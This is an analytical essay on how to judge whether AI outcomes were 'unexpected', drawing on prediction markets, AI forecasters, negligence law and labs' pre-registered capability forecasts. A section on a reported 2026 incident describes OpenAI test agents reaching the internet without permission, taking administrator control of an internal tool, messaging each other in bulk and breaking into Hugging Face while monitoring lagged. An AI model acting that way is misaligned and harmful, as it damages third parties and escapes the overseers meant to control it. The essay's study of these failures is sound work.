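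Polymarket's contract is a more extreme case. On it, 929 people traded about $1 million, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades. "Yes" would pay out only if one of two named prize competitions recognized a winner, and its price ended at 0.1 cents. Someone who took that price as the expectation would calculate 10 bits of surprise at a gold medal that AI had already won. The following year's price also failed to reflect AI's results. "Yes" cost 82 cents in June 2026, but Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) listed it at 22% in August, after AI systems had scored a perfect 42 out of 42.

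A Millennium problem can be proved without a prize being awarded. Octagon AI describes a contract on the next prize award whose price peaked at 40% in February 2026 and had fallen to 15% by April. That low price may turn out to be right. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't seek the money. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), the institute that awards the prizes requires mathematicians to understand a proof and broadly accept it, so verification by a computer is not enough.

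"Solved by AI" is just as ambiguous. When users of one Manifold market asked whether a problem solved jointly by a person and an AI would count, they learned that a human could not contribute any part of the solution. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively over months, so the Riemann proof would fail this test. The Metaculus question has a similar condition and also requires a peer-reviewed publication. Its forecasters may therefore have thought a proof more likely than their answers imply, which would make the surprisals in the first two rows of the table too high.

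### Few traders and missing questions

In a thin market, where few people trade, a single purchase can move the price a long way, and correcting a bad price earns too little to be worth an expert's time. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* had 46 traders and gave a 55% chance to 2025–2029. A nearly identical Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, had 53 traders and about four times the trading volume, and gave the same period 31%. The prices may be from different days, but the same event has about twice the surprisal under the second market. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* found only about $2,600 in visible orders for Polymarket's 2026 Olympiad contract. The Metaculus forecast from June 2026 came from 17 people.

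Often there is no market on the relevant question. After reports that Google DeepMind was close to solving Navier–Stokes with the mathematician Javier Gómez Serrano, someone opened the Manifold market *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, which was priced at 13%. OpenAI then solved the problem. A trader who had been sure that some AI would solve it could not have expressed that belief in this market, because it covered only a result from Serrano and DeepMind.

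Somebody has to imagine a behavior before opening a market on it, and people are least likely to imagine the behaviors that would surprise them most. A trader in 2022 could have bet on benchmark scores, but would probably not have looked for a contract on whether PaLM could translate Bengali. Market records will therefore contain too few surprises about behaviors nobody had considered.

### Traders who already know

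People inside a lab may know a result before traders do. In an account quoted by Willison, OpenAI says it heard rumors on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its agents to work. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, three days before the public announcement. Anyone on the project could have made nearly risk-free bets in between.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Nobody has said publicly which bets were involved. The data company Unusual Whales separately flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected inside trades around OpenAI events since March 2023, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*. It relied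 on signs such as the age of an account and the size of the bet, so some of the 77 may be innocent.

Suspected insider betting also occurs outside AI. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes a Norwegian investigation into a surge of bets on María Corina Machado hours before she won the Nobel Peace Prize. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that exchanges had courted insiders because their bets carry a "signal". By June 2026 the exchanges were trying to curb insider betting, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

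Insider trading can be useful to someone who only wants the best forecast, but it causes trouble when the price is supposed to represent what the public expected. If employees had pushed a Navier–Stokes contract to 90% on 7 September, the announcement would have carried only 0.15 bits of surprisal, although almost everyone who read it was amazed. A price from before anyone knew the result avoids this problem, but using one requires finding out when the first people learned it.

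### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasters could fill the gaps left by missing questions, because anyone can ask them any question. They are usually language models connected to a program that guides them through searching, reasoning and combining several estimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one for the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, it cited 212 sources and estimated 7%. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. This agreement is encouraging, but the question won't resolve for years, and the two systems could share mistakes if they read the same sources.

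More systematic evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from forecasting platforms. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15%. The test therefore found no clear difference, but it did not establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

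Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone then and barely updated their answers, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Since the AI systems answer newer questions, the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In February, Good Judgment reported another concern from some superforecasters, that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

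Metaculus avoids the old baseline by giving the same new questions to a team of professional forecasters and a team of leading AI systems. The professionals led in all four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by 9 to 20 points per question. In early 2026 they led by only 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, and the 95% interval included a small AI lead. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means that the outcome had about 0.29 bits more surprisal under the AI team's forecast than under the professionals' forecast, and a 1.25-point lead means about 0.02 bits more. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. By November, Alexander considered AI forecasters equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions.

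Good Judgment's remaining objection, that AI forecasters may rely on market prices, matters more for measuring surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute had found earlier that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when it could see them. In a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, also described by Good Judgment, an AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning for one decision included a statement that it had relied heavily on market trackers. A forecaster that mostly copies the market may be accurate, but it doesn't give us a second observer, because its surprisal will be the market's, including any effect of thin trading or inside knowledge.

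Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI progress either. Alexander writes that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI every year, although some experts he consulted doubt that this reveals a problem with the forecasters' methods. One mistaken belief about the speed of progress can produce many wrong forecasts at once.

### Measuring surprise with a language model's beliefs

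Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, use a language model as the observer in a system that searches datasets for surprising findings. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and then measures how far the result changed the model's beliefs:

1. It asks the model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, and counts the "true" answers.
2. It runs the test, shows the model the result and asks *n* more times.
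3. It turns the first count into a prior, which is a range of plausible probabilities with a weight on each. It adds the second count to get the posterior.
4. It calculates the Bayesian surprise between the two, but only counts the finding as surprising if the average belief has crossed 50%.

Suppose the model answers "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. Its average belief falls from 75% to 45%, and the Bayesian surprise is 3.5 bits. The second average is as high as 45% because the method pools the answers from before and after the test.

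This number depends on how many times the model is asked, because the method treats each repeated answer as fresh evidence. With 16 "true" answers out of 20 before and 2 out of 20 after, the model's answers shift by the same proportions, but the Bayesian surprise is 7.2 bits. This does no harm when the model is asked about every hypothesis the same number of times, as a search requires, but the result isn't comparable with a surprise in bits from a market or a survey.

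Agarwal and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 21 datasets, allowing 500 hypotheses per run. The system found 5% to 29% more results that surprised the model than rival search methods did. In a human study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised specialists in the field, which makes GPT-4o a usable but imperfect first filter.

### An observer without hindsight

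A language model whose training data end in December 2025 has an advantage over every human witness, because it contains no record of a result from 2026 and questioning it doesn't add one. Researchers could keep the model and ask it years later, as many times as they like, how likely that result was. They could do this even for an event that nobody had thought to ask about in advance.

It is hard to keep an AI forecaster from learning the outcome. Companies may update a model after its stated cutoff, and a forecaster that searches the web can find a page that someone edited after the event. Telling a newer model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome works badly. An old model without web access is safer but may be missing months of relevant news. A model with data up to December 2025 would not have heard of the Navier–Stokes solution when estimating the chance of a Riemann proof the following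 November. Researchers could supply dated documents from those months, but knowing what happened might influence which documents they choose.

Being asked a question can also be evidence about its answer. Asked for the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, Claude gave 0.05%, or 11 bits of surprisal, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". According to Mowshowitz, Claude's biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as evidence that the proof might already exist. If people are 100 times as likely to ask once there is a proof, the estimate should rise from 0.05% to about 5%, which lowers the surprisal to 4.4 bits.

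Being asked about an event can be evidence that it happened, and a forecaster trying to be right should adjust for that. But a researcher who wants to know what someone would have expected beforehand needs the answer without this adjustment. One remedy is to mix the question about the real event with many similar questions about things that never happened, so that being asked is no longer informative.

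### Forecasts that begin with "if"

Many expectations about AI are conditional, such as whether a model would pass a certain test if a lab trained it with ten times the computing power. If the lab never trains the model, nobody can score the forecast, and a market has to refund its traders. Markets have few conditional questions. AI forecasters answer them readily, but Alexander reports that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters in November 2026.

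A conditional forecast also differs from a claim about causes. A lab is more likely to pay for a large run if its small trials went well, so news that the run has gone ahead is a reason to expect a good result. This is no problem for measuring surprise, because the observer should use all the information available at the time. But the forecast misleads someone who wants to know what the extra computing power achieved, since part of the success would be due to whatever made the small trials promising.

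The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI forecasters can tell the two apart. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the odds for each branch. Repeating the largest AI training runs in this way would be too expensive.

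## Whose expectations should count?

Surveys, curves, markets and AI forecasters often give different probabilities for the same event, so anyone who calls it unexpected has to choose among them. The right choice depends on the purpose of the claim. After a break-in in the summer of 2026, for example, researchers, lab staff, lawyers and politicians argued about what people should have expected, but they did not all need to judge surprise by the same observer's expectations.

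### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 about 700 of these agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform more than 18 million software developers use. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what the company had seen:

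| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent posting on a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Let the tests continue |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the internal network | Staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of an internal software tool | Made partial fixes and resumed on 7 July |
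| 20 July | Confirmation that its models had broken into Hugging Face on 10–13 July | Shut down the research models on 23 July |

Roughly 1,200 agents had been using the internal tool as a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Whether the breach was unexpected depends first on which outcome is being predicted. Barry (2026) explains in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that Epoch AI already expected leading models to be capable of this kind of attack, based on benchmarks and expert assessments. That forecast was about capability. Whether the agents would attack a real company without permission is a separate question about their behavior, and whether OpenAI would let them get that far is a question about OpenAI.

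Some employees had worried about the last of these. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives months earlier, saying that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. In the emails as quoted, the employees warned of a weakness but didn't give a probability that anything would go wrong.

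### Scientific claims and safety decisions

In a scientific claim, surprise should usually be measured against the forecast of the best public method at the time. Other researchers can repeat that forecast, and if it is badly wrong, they learn that the method left something out. They learn much less from a professor's private surprise, because they can't tell whether the professor had read the relevant papers.

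The main objection to public methods is that public data may be months behind what a lab knows. OpenAI's loss curves, for example, were private until November 2026. In Mowshowitz's example, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That became hard to defend once METR added unreleased models to the graph and the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. People relying on the public method would have been surprised by something Anthropic's staff could already see.

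I think the public method is still the right choice, as long as the claim includes the method's name and date. "Unexpected under the best public curve of June 2026" is a useful statement about public knowledge. It becomes misleading only when someone shortens it to "unexpected". Researchers can also find it hard to agree on the best method, especially after the result has made one look good, so they should choose the method in advance or report how surprising the result was under several.

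For a lab's safety decisions, the expectations of the team that trained the model are a better standard than the public's, because the lab bases its safeguards on that team's understanding. If the team gave a result a 2% chance and it happened, the team's understanding may be wrong in other ways too, which is a reason to pause and investigate. The public's surprise at the same result gives the lab no such reason.

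A team that never forms a definite expectation is hard to surprise, and a team with a deadline can explain away each odd result as it arrives. OpenAI staff noticed the agents' activity and decided the run could continue, so a rule to stop when the people in charge are surprised might not have stopped it. A lab could instead act on the forecast of whichever well-informed employee is most worried, including security staff. That would sometimes halt work for no good reason, but a few days' delay does much less harm than a breach.

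### What a reasonable developer would have foreseen

Lawyers have been deciding whose expectations count for much longer than AI researchers have. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawsuits against AI companies would most likely be for negligence, and that plaintiffs would have to show that the lab failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. An article by the law firm BTO, also titled *When AI goes rogue*, treats foreseeability as important too, along with who controlled the AI tool and which safeguards it had.

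In law, "foreseeable" means what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not the defendant did. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbor's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. For an AI company, the equivalent observer is a reasonably careful developer with the information such a developer would have had or looked for.

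Foreseeable doesn't mean likely either. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a defendant is negligent if

> B < P × L

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a breach would cost $20 million and it would cost $200,000 to cut the test agents off from the internet. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of a breach is above 1%. If a reasonable developer would have put it at 5%, the breach was foreseeable, although it would still have given that developer 4.3 bits of surprisal. A company can therefore be honestly surprised and still be liable.

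Whether a harm was foreseeable depends partly on how broadly a court describes it. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that 700 agents would enter Hugging Face's systems in the second week of July. But courts generally ask only whether the defendant could have foreseen that kind of harm, such as agents in a hacking test getting out and attacking somebody's computers. Each incident makes such harm easier to foresee. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. A lab that has a similar breach in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

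This standard has two problems. The first is that only a few companies train models of this kind, so there is little ordinary practice to compare a defendant with, and the whole industry may be careless. Courts can deal with this to some extent. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tugs did not generally carry them. The second problem is hindsight bias. Judges and jurors know that the breach happened, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that this knowledge will make it look more foreseeable than it was. Dated evidence, such as an alert that staff read on 27 June, helps because it shows what they knew at the time.

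One lawsuit over the breach concerns what OpenAI actually knew, beyond what it should have known. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that a public interest law group is suing the company. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes the suit's allegation, which is not a court finding, that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards.

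Some laws use a different observer or none at all. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Britain's main hacking offence requires a person to have intended to gain unauthorized access, which doesn't seem to have been the case here. That offence depends on what the people involved actually thought, not on what a reasonable developer would have expected. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity because it creates risks that nobody can fully remove. American courts have long treated blasting this way, and whoever sets off the explosives pays for the damage even if they were careful. Under such a rule, a developer would gain little by proving that an incident was a surprise. It might have to pay for harm that no one could have prevented, but it would have a strong reason to find out what its models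 can do.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

Three years before the breach, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had made surprise the basis of an argument for new laws. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics. They described an "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

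1. A model's overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but particular abilities can improve suddenly.
2. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task.
3. Users can add abilities after release by training the model further, connecting it to tools or finding better prompts.
4. Rules that apply only to sensitive uses, such as policing, may therefore come too late. Governments should require developers to assess the risks of a model and let outside experts examine it before release, and might require licenses.

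The evidence involves the expectations of different observers. The sudden jumps reported in the work on emergence by Wei and colleagues would surprise someone who extrapolates from the scores of smaller models. A footnote cites results that came sooner than forecasters and machine-learning researchers had expected. Other examples concern the developers' expectations, as when users found that GPT-3 did much better on some problems if they asked it to reason step by step.

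The argument works only if the developer itself can't predict the behavior. If only outsiders were surprised, a law requiring labs to publish what they know would solve much of the problem. Mandatory tests make more sense if the lab doesn't know either, or if others can't trust it to disclose what it knows. The step-by-step prompts are therefore better evidence than the missed forecasts, because OpenAI had the model and could have tried such a prompt at any time.

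The argument might not need surprise. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If tests then show that it can, the result carries only 3.3 bits of surprisal, but a 10% chance was already much too high to release the model untested. Anderljung and colleagues in effect allow for this by defining the models they want to regulate as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities. But no finite set of tests can rule out every hidden capability, so without some estimate of probability, the same argument would justify restricting any model forever.

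### Testing whether developers can predict their models

A regulator could find out how well a developer understands its model by asking for predictions. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organization GovAI, calls this a *prediction evaluation* and describes how it might work under a licensing system:

1. The developer submits its model with the results of its own tests.
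2. The regulator writes new tests of the same general kind, but with more varied inputs.
3. The developer's staff work in a monitored room where they can't run the model. They read a detailed description of each test and predict whether the model will succeed.
4. Somebody runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until the predictions improve. The idea is that a developer who can't predict a model's behavior on new tests probably can't predict it in the real world either, where users will try many things no tester thought of.

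Yes-or-no accuracy is a poor way to score a developer's predictions. If a model passes 10 of 100 tests, a developer that predicts failure every time will be right 90 times without understanding the model. Asking for probabilities and using a proper scoring rule would be better. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. If the developer can't beat that group, its detailed knowledge isn't improving its predictions.

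Chan raises other objections. It might be simpler to run a wider range of ordinary tests and skip the predictions, since a model that passes them all may be safe even if some of the results were surprising. Developers might also all predict so badly that their scores don't distinguish them. A regulator would want to penalize underestimates of a dangerous capability more heavily than overestimates, but then developers would learn to overestimate everything. One remedy is to grade the reasoning behind the predictions as well. Accurate predictions also don't show that a model is safe, since a developer who correctly predicts that its model will help with every request for a weapon gets a perfect score.

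The AI researcher Alex Turner once proposed a much stricter test. A government would choose a few hundred prompts, such as "In the year 2042, humans finally", and the developer would have to predict the model's probabilities for the next token without running it. The developer might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". If the model's actual probability for "unlocked" were 8%, that prediction would be off by one bit. Developers whose average error exceeded a fixed limit could not deploy the model and might have to stop training it. They also couldn't use other AI systems to help unless they could predict those systems equally well.

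Such a rule would in practice have banned powerful models for a long time. Turner thought that probably no one could predict even a model with 6.3 million parameters this closely, though that is tiny by today's standards. Turner welcomed a long halt but accepted that the test might be so strict that even people who understood a model well in other ways could never pass it. A looser limit would make the test passable, but a developer might then pass it without understanding what matters.

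Turner no longer endorses the proposal because he no longer believes that models trained only to predict text are likely to become deceptive, or that training very large ones is therefore inherently dangerous. The proposal also seems badly suited to the agents of 2026. A developer could predict single tokens fairly well and still have no idea what 1,200 agents will do once they start messaging each other.

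### Warning the public

If the purpose is to warn people, their own expectations matter most. Citizens and policymakers have to prepare for what AI systems will do, and a warning is useful to them only if it changes what they expect. A hospital with no plans for a behavior is unprepared even if a few specialists predicted it. The objection is that public surprise is weak evidence about the system, because almost any technical result will surprise people who have never heard of the field. A lab can also cause public surprise by keeping quiet.

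METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much more insiders can know than the public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also shared forecasts of a future model's results, so there are forecasts to compare the results with, but almost nobody outside the company can see them.

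*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but said it had not reached a doubling. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. These statements are compatible, but a reader of the public version would probably have imagined a figure well below two.

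The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy refers to it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses a threshold if it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. The lab's own expectation is therefore enough. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

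Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from showing readers most of its best evidence that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material. The public evidence supports only a vague conclusion. Brinsa reports that the speed-up in benchmark scores could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on what one assumes about the distribution of task difficulty, and that most of these assumptions fit about equally well.

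Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. This argument is serious and not only commercial, since faster competitors could make AI more dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, still argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge how well the evaluators did their job. Outside scientists also have different incentives from lab employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from rapid progress. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A lab could also delay publication, since details that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year.

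Even well-informed outsiders disagreed about how surprising METR's finding was. Mowshowitz was not surprised by it, but was surprised that so many others were, including METR. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Yet six weeks earlier, Anthropic's public system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Mowshowitz argues that people at the labs had been saying for months that their secret information pointed to rapid progress, so outsiders could have believed them.

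### Reasons to say "unexpected"

Outsiders' skepticism was reasonable, because people at AI labs can have reasons to exaggerate. Suppose an outsider gives a large acceleration a 30% chance, and thinks a lab would announce one 90% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the outsider's probability should rise only to 39%. If an independent evaluator would report an acceleration 90% of the time if it were real but only 15% if it weren't, the evaluator's report alone would raise the probability from 30% to 72%. The same reasoning applies to claims of surprise, because several kinds of speaker can benefit from calling a behavior "unexpected".

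Calling an outcome unexpected can excuse a failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* mentions "outcomes that developers may not have anticipated". Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "autonomous" help the company's defense by drawing attention to the model and away from the managers who set its limits. The dated alerts and the decisions to continue after them are documented, but it is conjecture that OpenAI chose its words to reduce its liability. OpenAI also admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which suggests that avoiding blame was not its only aim, though it added that this was clear "with the benefit of hindsight".

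Surprise can also advertise a model, because a program that surprises its own makers sounds powerful. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that OpenAI's description of the breach drew both criticism and requests for more details. In the Bengali case, CBS broadcast a false claim, supported by a Google executive's remarks, that made Google's technology sound more impressive than it was. Neither case includes evidence that anyone planned the publicity.

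People who want to slow AI down and people who want to release it can both use surprise as a warning. Anderljung and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. They cite this in support of stricter rules, but it could equally support releasing the model to a million people as soon as possible.

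People also have reasons to deny surprise. A plaintiff wants the harm to look foreseeable, and a commentator gains a reputation for foresight by saying the news was obvious. Whatever the speaker's motive, the best check is a dated record of what they expected. Without one, a listener can at least ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing even if it were false.

### When every informed observer is wrong

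A claim of surprise can depend on an observer and still be factual, so it can matter even if some people were surprised and others weren't. Whether a town is far away depends on where one starts, but its distance from any particular place is the same for everyone who measures it. Similarly, if a forecaster gave an event a 2% chance on 1 June, people who expected the event can check this as easily as people who didn't.

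The reply also assumes that informed observers always disagree. In METR's 2025 trial, both groups of experts and the programmers themselves wrongly predicted that AI would save time. No insider knew better, because nobody had the result yet. Since they all made the same mistake, one person's ignorance can't explain it. Either the information available to them in early 2025 was misleading, or they all misread it.

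Other cases are less clear. Steinhardt and the Hypermind forecasters both underestimated early progress on benchmarks, and Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher had expected even less. But the people building the record-breaking models had early results that the others lacked, so this was a shared error among outsiders. Showing that everyone was surprised would require evidence that the model builders were surprised too.

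Even a mistake that everybody makes doesn't prove that an outcome was unpredictable. Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same errors, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than ten. In the productivity trial, a small pilot study might have corrected them all.

Still, it matters whether an outcome surprised everyone or only some people. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen a harm, a negligence claim will probably fail, and the victims will bear the loss unless the law makes developers pay regardless of fault. When everyone's forecast was wrong, a lab has reason to prefer precautions that don't depend on accurate forecasts. For example, it can disconnect its test agents from the internet without first predicting what they would do there.

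## Should labs register capability predictions before training?

A lab can check how well it understands its models by writing down what it expects of the next one before training it. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predictions the company made by extending curves fitted to much smaller models.

### The GPT-4 predictions

One prediction was for the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. Another was for its performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems whose answers are tested automatically.

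| | Final loss | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model used in the fit | At most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation | At most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's computation |
| When OpenAI fixed the prediction | Shortly after the run began, without using partial results | Before the run ended, using only information from before it began |
| What it left out | Text other than code | The 15 hardest problems |
| Outcome | Very close | Close overall, but too high for the easiest group of problems |

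For HumanEval, OpenAI measured how often each model solved each problem, took the logarithm of each pass rate and averaged the results. This average roughly followed a power law in the computation *C*:

> −(average of ln(pass rate)) = α / C^k

If *k* were 0.1, for example, a thousand times more computation would halve the left side. If the small model's value were 2, a typical pass rate of 14%, the predicted value for the large model would be 1, a typical pass rate of 37%.

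People usually quote the average pass rate, not the average logarithm of the pass rate. For two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the average pass rate is 50%, while the average logarithm corresponds to a pass rate of 30%. OpenAI could therefore predict the average logarithm well without having predicted the 67% that GPT-4 scored on the whole test.

A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every small model had solved at least once in many attempts. This restriction is statistically sensible, but it excludes any ability the small models lacked completely, and those abilities are the most likely to surprise people later.

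OpenAI also gives an example of a capability that was hard to predict. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was good when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Readers have to trust OpenAI about when it made the predictions, because it published them together with the results. Its description includes no exact date, probability range or outside record. The company planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become "a common goal in the field".

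Some later forecasts partly meet the standard of public registration before training. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a forecast of the largest model's score on a set of school science questions. The forecast was slightly too low, but Meta also published it together with the result. Ruan and colleagues publicly registered their fitted curves, though their method needs a model's scores on easier benchmarks. In autumn 2026 Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of a future model's results, but almost nobody else can see those forecasts.

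### Forecasts that nobody can score

Companies have also agreed to make forecasts, which is easier than registering them. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter has to divide risks into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

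This comes close to registration, but each company defines its own tiers, and nobody can properly score a range of dates without a probability attached. If a company wrote "between 2026 and 2029" and the model arrived in 2028, we would learn very little about how good the estimate was.

The companies' own safety frameworks also involve forecasts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use them to specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical skills make and use biological or chemical weapons. Specifying a capability this way identifies an outcome to watch for without estimating how likely it is.

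The forecasting clauses have been loose. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required staff to make "informal forecasts" of whether more training and better prompting would raise test results before the next full round of tests. OpenAI promised in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, to forecast how risks would develop so that it had time to prepare safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests, whose alert levels depend on an implicit forecast. Suppose a model that scores 60% would be dangerous, the next tests are three months away, and scores could rise by at most 5 points a month. The alert then has to be set at 45%. Whoever chose that level has predicted a maximum rate of progress, and registering the prediction would let others check it.

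Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research shows how much can depend on such a forecast. Relying on expected progress is a cautious way to use a threshold, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But nobody can score a forecast worded as "we expect" without a rate of progress, a period and a method of measurement. If progress was slower than expected, outsiders would want to know whether Anthropic had put the chance of meeting the threshold at 55% or 95%.

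A law requiring registration would also need to specify which models it covers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic has argued for 10²⁵ since June 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single run. A 10²⁶ threshold would therefore miss some of the models for which a forecast matters most. It would work better to apply the requirement to each company's most capable planned model.

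### What registration changed in other sciences

OpenAI made predictions because a run the size of GPT-4's was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company wanted evidence from small runs that the large one would work. A forecast can also give security staff months to prepare for a dangerous capability. Registering the forecast creates a record that the lab can't revise after seeing the result, and makes it harder to report only the tests that went as expected.

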